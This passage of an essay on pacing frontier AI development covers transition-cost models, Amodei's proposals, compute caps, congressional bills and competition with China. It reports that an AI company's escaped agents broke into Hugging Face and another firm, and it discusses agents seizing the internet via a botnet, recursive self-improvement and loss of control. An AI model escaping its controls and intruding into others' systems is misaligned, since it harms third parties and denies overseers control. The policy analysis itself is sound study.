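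A person who does want a slower pace passes the test, but we can still ask whether, if fifteen years is better than four, thirty would be better still, or a hundred. Someone who always says yes really objects to the endpoint and should argue against that instead. Enthusiasts who always want to go faster face the same question in reverse.

Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of a transition can be a reason to oppose a change, even for someone who doesn't think the present state is ideal. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, for example, but switching might cost the United States more than it gained. They add that people easily exaggerate such costs, which arise once, while the benefits of a better state last forever.

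That warning applies less strongly to pace. A country that changes slowly still gets the permanent benefits and loses only what it would have enjoyed in the meantime. Transition costs should therefore matter much more in choosing a pace than in choosing an endpoint.

Because people judge these costs partly by intuition, Bostrom and Ord propose a second test. Suppose a poison in the water will lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment cancels the effect. Years later the poison disappears, and people are about to become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, which suggests that raising intelligence would have been good from the start. To apply the test to pace, suppose a chip shortage slows the spread of AI and a government offsets it with a subsidy. When the shortage ends, AI will spread faster than before unless the government withdraws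 the subsidy. Withdrawing a subsidy is normal, unlike adding poison, so this test reveals little about pace.

It is more useful to work out the best pace from its costs. Suppose a transition takes *T* years and adoption rises steadily throughout. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of the finished technology, and let the harm from haste be *K*/*T*, so that taking twice as long halves it. Compared with getting the whole benefit at once and without harm, the loss is

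$$L(T) = \frac{K}{T} + \frac{BT}{2}$$

The loss is smallest when *T* is the square root of 2*K*/*B*. If *B* is 10 and *K* is 500, the best transition takes ten years and loses 100, while five years and twenty years would each lose 125. Someone who accepts these numbers can reject both the faster and the slower transition without bias toward the status quo, because ten years would be best whatever the current pace was.

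Grief for lost places and plans cut short belong in *K*, along with lost wages. The best transition length grows with the square root of *K*, so counting these losses changes the answer less than one might expect. If counting them raises *K* by 44 percent, from 500 to 720, the best transition takes twelve years instead of ten. Counting them would justify twenty years only if it quadrupled *K* to 2,000.

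## Setting the pace of AI

Working out the best length for a transition is of little use unless somebody can set its pace. In 2026 many of the people who build AI began asking for the means to do so. They called this pacing, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed. Pacing affects how fast capabilities advance, whereas the automation taxes economists have studied affect how fast AI is adopted. A country could therefore slow the development of AI while its firms replace workers as fast as before, or faster.

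### The open letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

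A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

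The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development". It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign it while disagreeing about when to use the tools. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he thought most of the signers he knew agreed. Such a slowdown would still leave lawmakers and workers less time than they have now.

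### Amodei's reasons

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down at once, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI has been improving drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building the next AI, which people in the industry call recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Amodei fears that RSI could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the models.

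The other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, such as one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models have the faults researchers need to study. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. The public would also have more time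 to decide how it wants to use AI.

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei wants to keep building AI for its benefits, but more slowly because of its risks. He doesn't compare the benefits and risks quantitatively.

About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and pacing delayed this by a year. About 31 million more people would die, or 0.4 percent of the world's population. On this rough estimate, and counting only lives, a year of pacing would be worthwhile if it cut more than about 0.4 percentage points from the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. It would have to cut about 4 points from the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

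By this count, Amodei's botnet would not justify the delay, since the damage would be mostly financial. The case for pacing depends on much worse outcomes. But the count probably overstates the harm of waiting, because doctors and biologists could keep using existing models, and clinical trials take years however good the AI is.

### Five principles and a 14-day wait

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed the outline of a federal law. Amodei still rejects stopping AI development altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

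His outline has five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks every time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
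3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help to improve the next one.
5. Above certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

The wait in the fourth principle would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full RSI, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, so a ban on all AI help with research would forbid much harmless work. A wait avoids having to decide which kinds of help are dangerous.

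Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which a new frontier model may do safety work but not research on more capable models. It has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

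But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month.

The effect of the November principles, which sound strict, would depend on the wording of the law, and this is another reason to wait for the details. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Amodei does now say that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes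 and welcomes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Inputs, gates and speed limits

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that people endorse pacing without saying how a government would do it. He distinguishes three kinds of instrument and would use all three in sequence.

Input limits restrict the resources that go into improving AI, mainly compute, the use of advanced chips. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose requiring companies to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for secret work on better models. An input limit slows careful and careless companies alike and doesn't require officials to agree on what counts as safe. It also loosens by itself as researchers find ways to get more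 out of each chip.

Safety gates stop a company until its model meets a standard, so the delay can be anything from zero to indefinite. Amodei's second and fifth principles are gates. So is another proposal by Lifland and colleagues, under which outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates. The proposal's example of a limit is less than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month. Even that would let a company create a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk the ideal approach, but also the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government, because estimates of risk are subjective.

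Speed limits restrict how much progress a company may make in a given time. If a law allowed ten points a year on some index of capability, a company that gained ten points by May would have to wait until January for more, even if its models were perfectly safe. Such a law requires an index that companies can't easily manipulate. Amodei also calls his waiting period a speed limit, but in Leicht's terms it is closer to an input limit, because it restricts which models may do research and doesn't limit how much those models may achieve.

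Leicht adds that a person can support pacing AI without supporting safety rules, or the reverse. Someone could support a cap on research compute but oppose most safety regulation, hoping that slower progress would let security teams and legislators cope without it. Someone else could want strict safety tests but not mind how fast companies move after passing them.

### How much time they would buy

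A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about 126 days in total, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about 37. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated these delays with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

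A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *w* be the length of the wait, and let *v* be the speed of research with the old or the new model. The time lost for each new model is

$$\text{time lost} = w\left(1 - \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

If the new model would make research 30 percent faster, a 60-day wait sets research back 14 days. If it would double the speed, the wait sets research back 30 days. So waiting delays progress most when models are improving in large steps, which is also when the danger is greatest.

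Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticized Bostrom's case for a quick launch, is scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI will be beyond control after six more generations of models. The waits would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days if all progress stopped during them. By the formula above, with each model doubling the speed of research, the delay would be only 42 days. Häggström had earlier compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. He now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

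Even a short wait can be useful, because it lets people examine a model before it starts to influence its successor. Bostrom would pause at the same point, although the pause in his example lasts 1.3 years. Two weeks is little time to examine a model. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping research on better models at 15 percent of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. In their example of an AI company today, this research takes 64 percent of compute, so the cap would cut that share by more than three quarters.

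Research would slow by less than a factor of four, because experiments depend on one another and extra chips can't all be useful at once. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. On that assumption, the speed of research grows roughly with the square root of compute, so the cap would roughly halve it. A year's progress would take two years, which agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate if the explosion would otherwise come after about a year.

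The effect would also wear off. If companies doubled their total compute every year, 15 percent of it would match their old research compute after about two years. Larsen and Dean think one more year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to prepare a more lasting arrangement. Researchers disagree about whether outsiders could verify that companies were keeping to a cap.

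### Slower research, faster deployment

A company that takes compute away from research can use it to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting the research share from 64 to 19 percent raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would then get 2.7 times as much compute, so they could run more agents for longer, probably at lower prices. This is a large part of the appeal of pacing, which Parrack defines as running research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Patients and scientists would wait longer for better models, but they would benefit from wider access to existing ones.

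Pacing could either reduce or increase the number of people looking for new work at once. In Levy Yeyati's model, peak displacement is proportional to both the share of tasks that AI eventually takes over and κ, the speed of adoption. On the slow path, where the share is 35 percent and κ is 0.30, the peak is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. Suppose pacing keeps models from improving for some years, so that they can take over only 25 percent of tasks in that time. If adoption continues at the same speed, the peak falls to 1.9 percent. But if cheaper access raises κ to 0.50, the peak rises to 3.1 percent.

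Cheap compute may not speed up adoption much. Privacy rules, old habits and the need to check AI's work hold back many firms more than the price does, and extra compute removes none of these. It would most help firms that already use agents heavily, such as software companies. So moving compute to customers probably wouldn't cause a sudden wave of layoffs across the economy, but we can't count on it to prevent one.

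| Measure | What it slows | Harm it could reduce | Effect on job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps with research | AI's work on its successors | Loss of control | Little |
| Cap on research compute | Capability progress | Dangerous abilities that arrive before defenses and laws | Fewer if models stay weaker, more if adoption speeds up |
| Safety gates | Models that fail a test | Misuse and loss of control | Little, unless many models fail |
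| Tax on automation | Adoption | Crowding among displaced workers | Spreads them over more years |

None of the five principles is aimed at job losses. Amodei discussed job losses separately in an essay in June, when Anthropic released a policy framework for displaced workers alongside a proposal for testing models. It makes sense to treat the two issues separately, because a model can pass every safety test and still do an accountant's job. Pacing helps the accountant only if a government uses the extra time to expand its capacity to retrain people, which a compute cap doesn't require it to do.

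Unlike Anthropic's other voluntary steps, its pause in releasing new models directly slows deployment. But the pause is meant to prevent misuse, and customers can still use the models already on sale.

### Bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

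All three bills therefore contain safety gates. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

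The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to speed because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would be a speed limit in Leicht's sense. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until the middle of 2028, a year and a half after the date Larsen and Dean propose for their cap. If Larsen and Dean are right about how close the danger is, the limit would come too late.

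Governments can move faster than this when they don't need a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down, though the downsides would be greater than if it had prepared. Leicht expects that, by default, if officials become alarmed before anyone has worked out a good method, they will simply shut down a company or two, or ban the release of new models.

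### Whether companies will slow down by themselves

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI". DMVs, the offices that issue driving licenses in many American states, are notorious for their queues. Sacks is also skeptical of RSI. According to Leicht, Sacks wants companies to use more compute for good products and less for a process they might not be able to control. Companies can do that without a new law, and Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers.

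A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. Suppose two companies each earn 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race, because racing leads to expensive accidents. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Whatever its competitor does, each company earns more by racing, so both race and earn 5. A law requiring both to slow down would leave each better off. They could also agree to slow down, but Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

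Anthropic gave up at least six weeks without any guarantee that others would do the same, so competition doesn't rule out voluntary restraint. Amodei hopes such steps will start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has echoed his call for guardrails. But supporting a law is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model, and Anthropic chose 14 days when it had no guarantee and 60 to 90 when the rule would apply to everyone. It is probably unwise to expect more than a few weeks from voluntary steps.

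Häggström rejects this way of reasoning. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. On this view, Anthropic should stop immediately and explain why. If the danger is as great as he believes, such a warning from a leading company might persuade governments more than any essay. But stopping might also just remove one of the more cautious companies from the race. Neither side has much evidence, because no leading AI company has tried it.

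### Opposition and backlash

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly agreed with Amodei's September essay, as did Elon Musk. Parekh writes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and that Washington then called the idea a hoax. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train their models, so Huang has a financial interest in fast progress. It is less obvious how the details of the idea would affect him financially, because moving compute from research to customers would keep the same chips in use.

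People who want AI to advance quickly also have a reason to support pacing. Leicht argues that the worst outcome for them is a crackdown close to nationalization, which governments are most likely to attempt if AI moves fast enough to frighten them. Rao (2026) sums this up in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis after a single crash is a small precedent for such a crackdown.

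Haste can also slow a company down even without a backlash. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Suppose a hurried company needs four months to build a model, but has a one-in-three chance of an accident that adds another three. It will take five months on average. A careful company that needs four and a half months, with a one-in-ten chance of the same accident, will take 4.8. With numbers like these, a company can pace itself somewhat without losing time. But the argument supports only as much caution as can save the time it takes, which is far less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

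### The race with China

The most common objection to pacing is that China would overtake the United States. Parekh reports that Amodei himself thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A one-year delay would use up all of it if Chinese companies kept up their current speed.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and might steal their designs. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This would protect the American lead only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, and it would not stop a Chinese company that had caught up from going ahead.

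Parrack argues, more boldly, that America's real advantage is its compute rather than its lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so it could match China's research with a small part of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and deployment. If China has one unit of compute and uses half for research, America can use the same amount for research and have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, enough for 17 times as many AI workers in its economy and defense. Parrack also thinks that a few months' lead means little while a foreign state could steal the models, and that pacing would give companies time to protect them.

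One objection he considers is that China could pool its compute while American companies remain divided. This is a serious problem for a strict cap. If four equal American companies shared the nine units, each would have 2.25, and a 15 percent cap would leave each with 0.34 for research. A single Chinese project that spent half of the country's compute on research would have 0.5. If speed grows with the square root of compute, each American company would progress about 18 percent more slowly than China and lose roughly two months of its lead every year, so a six-month lead would last almost three years. Under the 5 percent cap implied by the stricter proposal from Lifland and colleagues, the same lead would be gone within a year.

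So a government could probably keep a moderate cap for a year or two without losing its lead over China, even if China does everything it can to catch up. It could also loosen the cap if the lead became too small, provided it could measure Chinese progress in time.

Parrack's argument depends heavily on export controls, which limit how many advanced chips China can buy, and he also considers what would happen if they failed. If America's advantage in compute halved every year, it would fall from nine to one to about one to one after three years. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls along with pacing, and supports talks with China on safety. The two governments have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

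The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. How much this matters depends on what a small lead is worth. If AI improves gradually, a country with nine times the compute can recover from falling a few months behind, and it can defend itself with far more AI in the meantime. If the first country to reach full RSI pulls away permanently, extra copies of an older model may be little help against a much better one. A few months could then decide which country leads for good, but that country would also be running the process that Amodei thinks no company should attempt.
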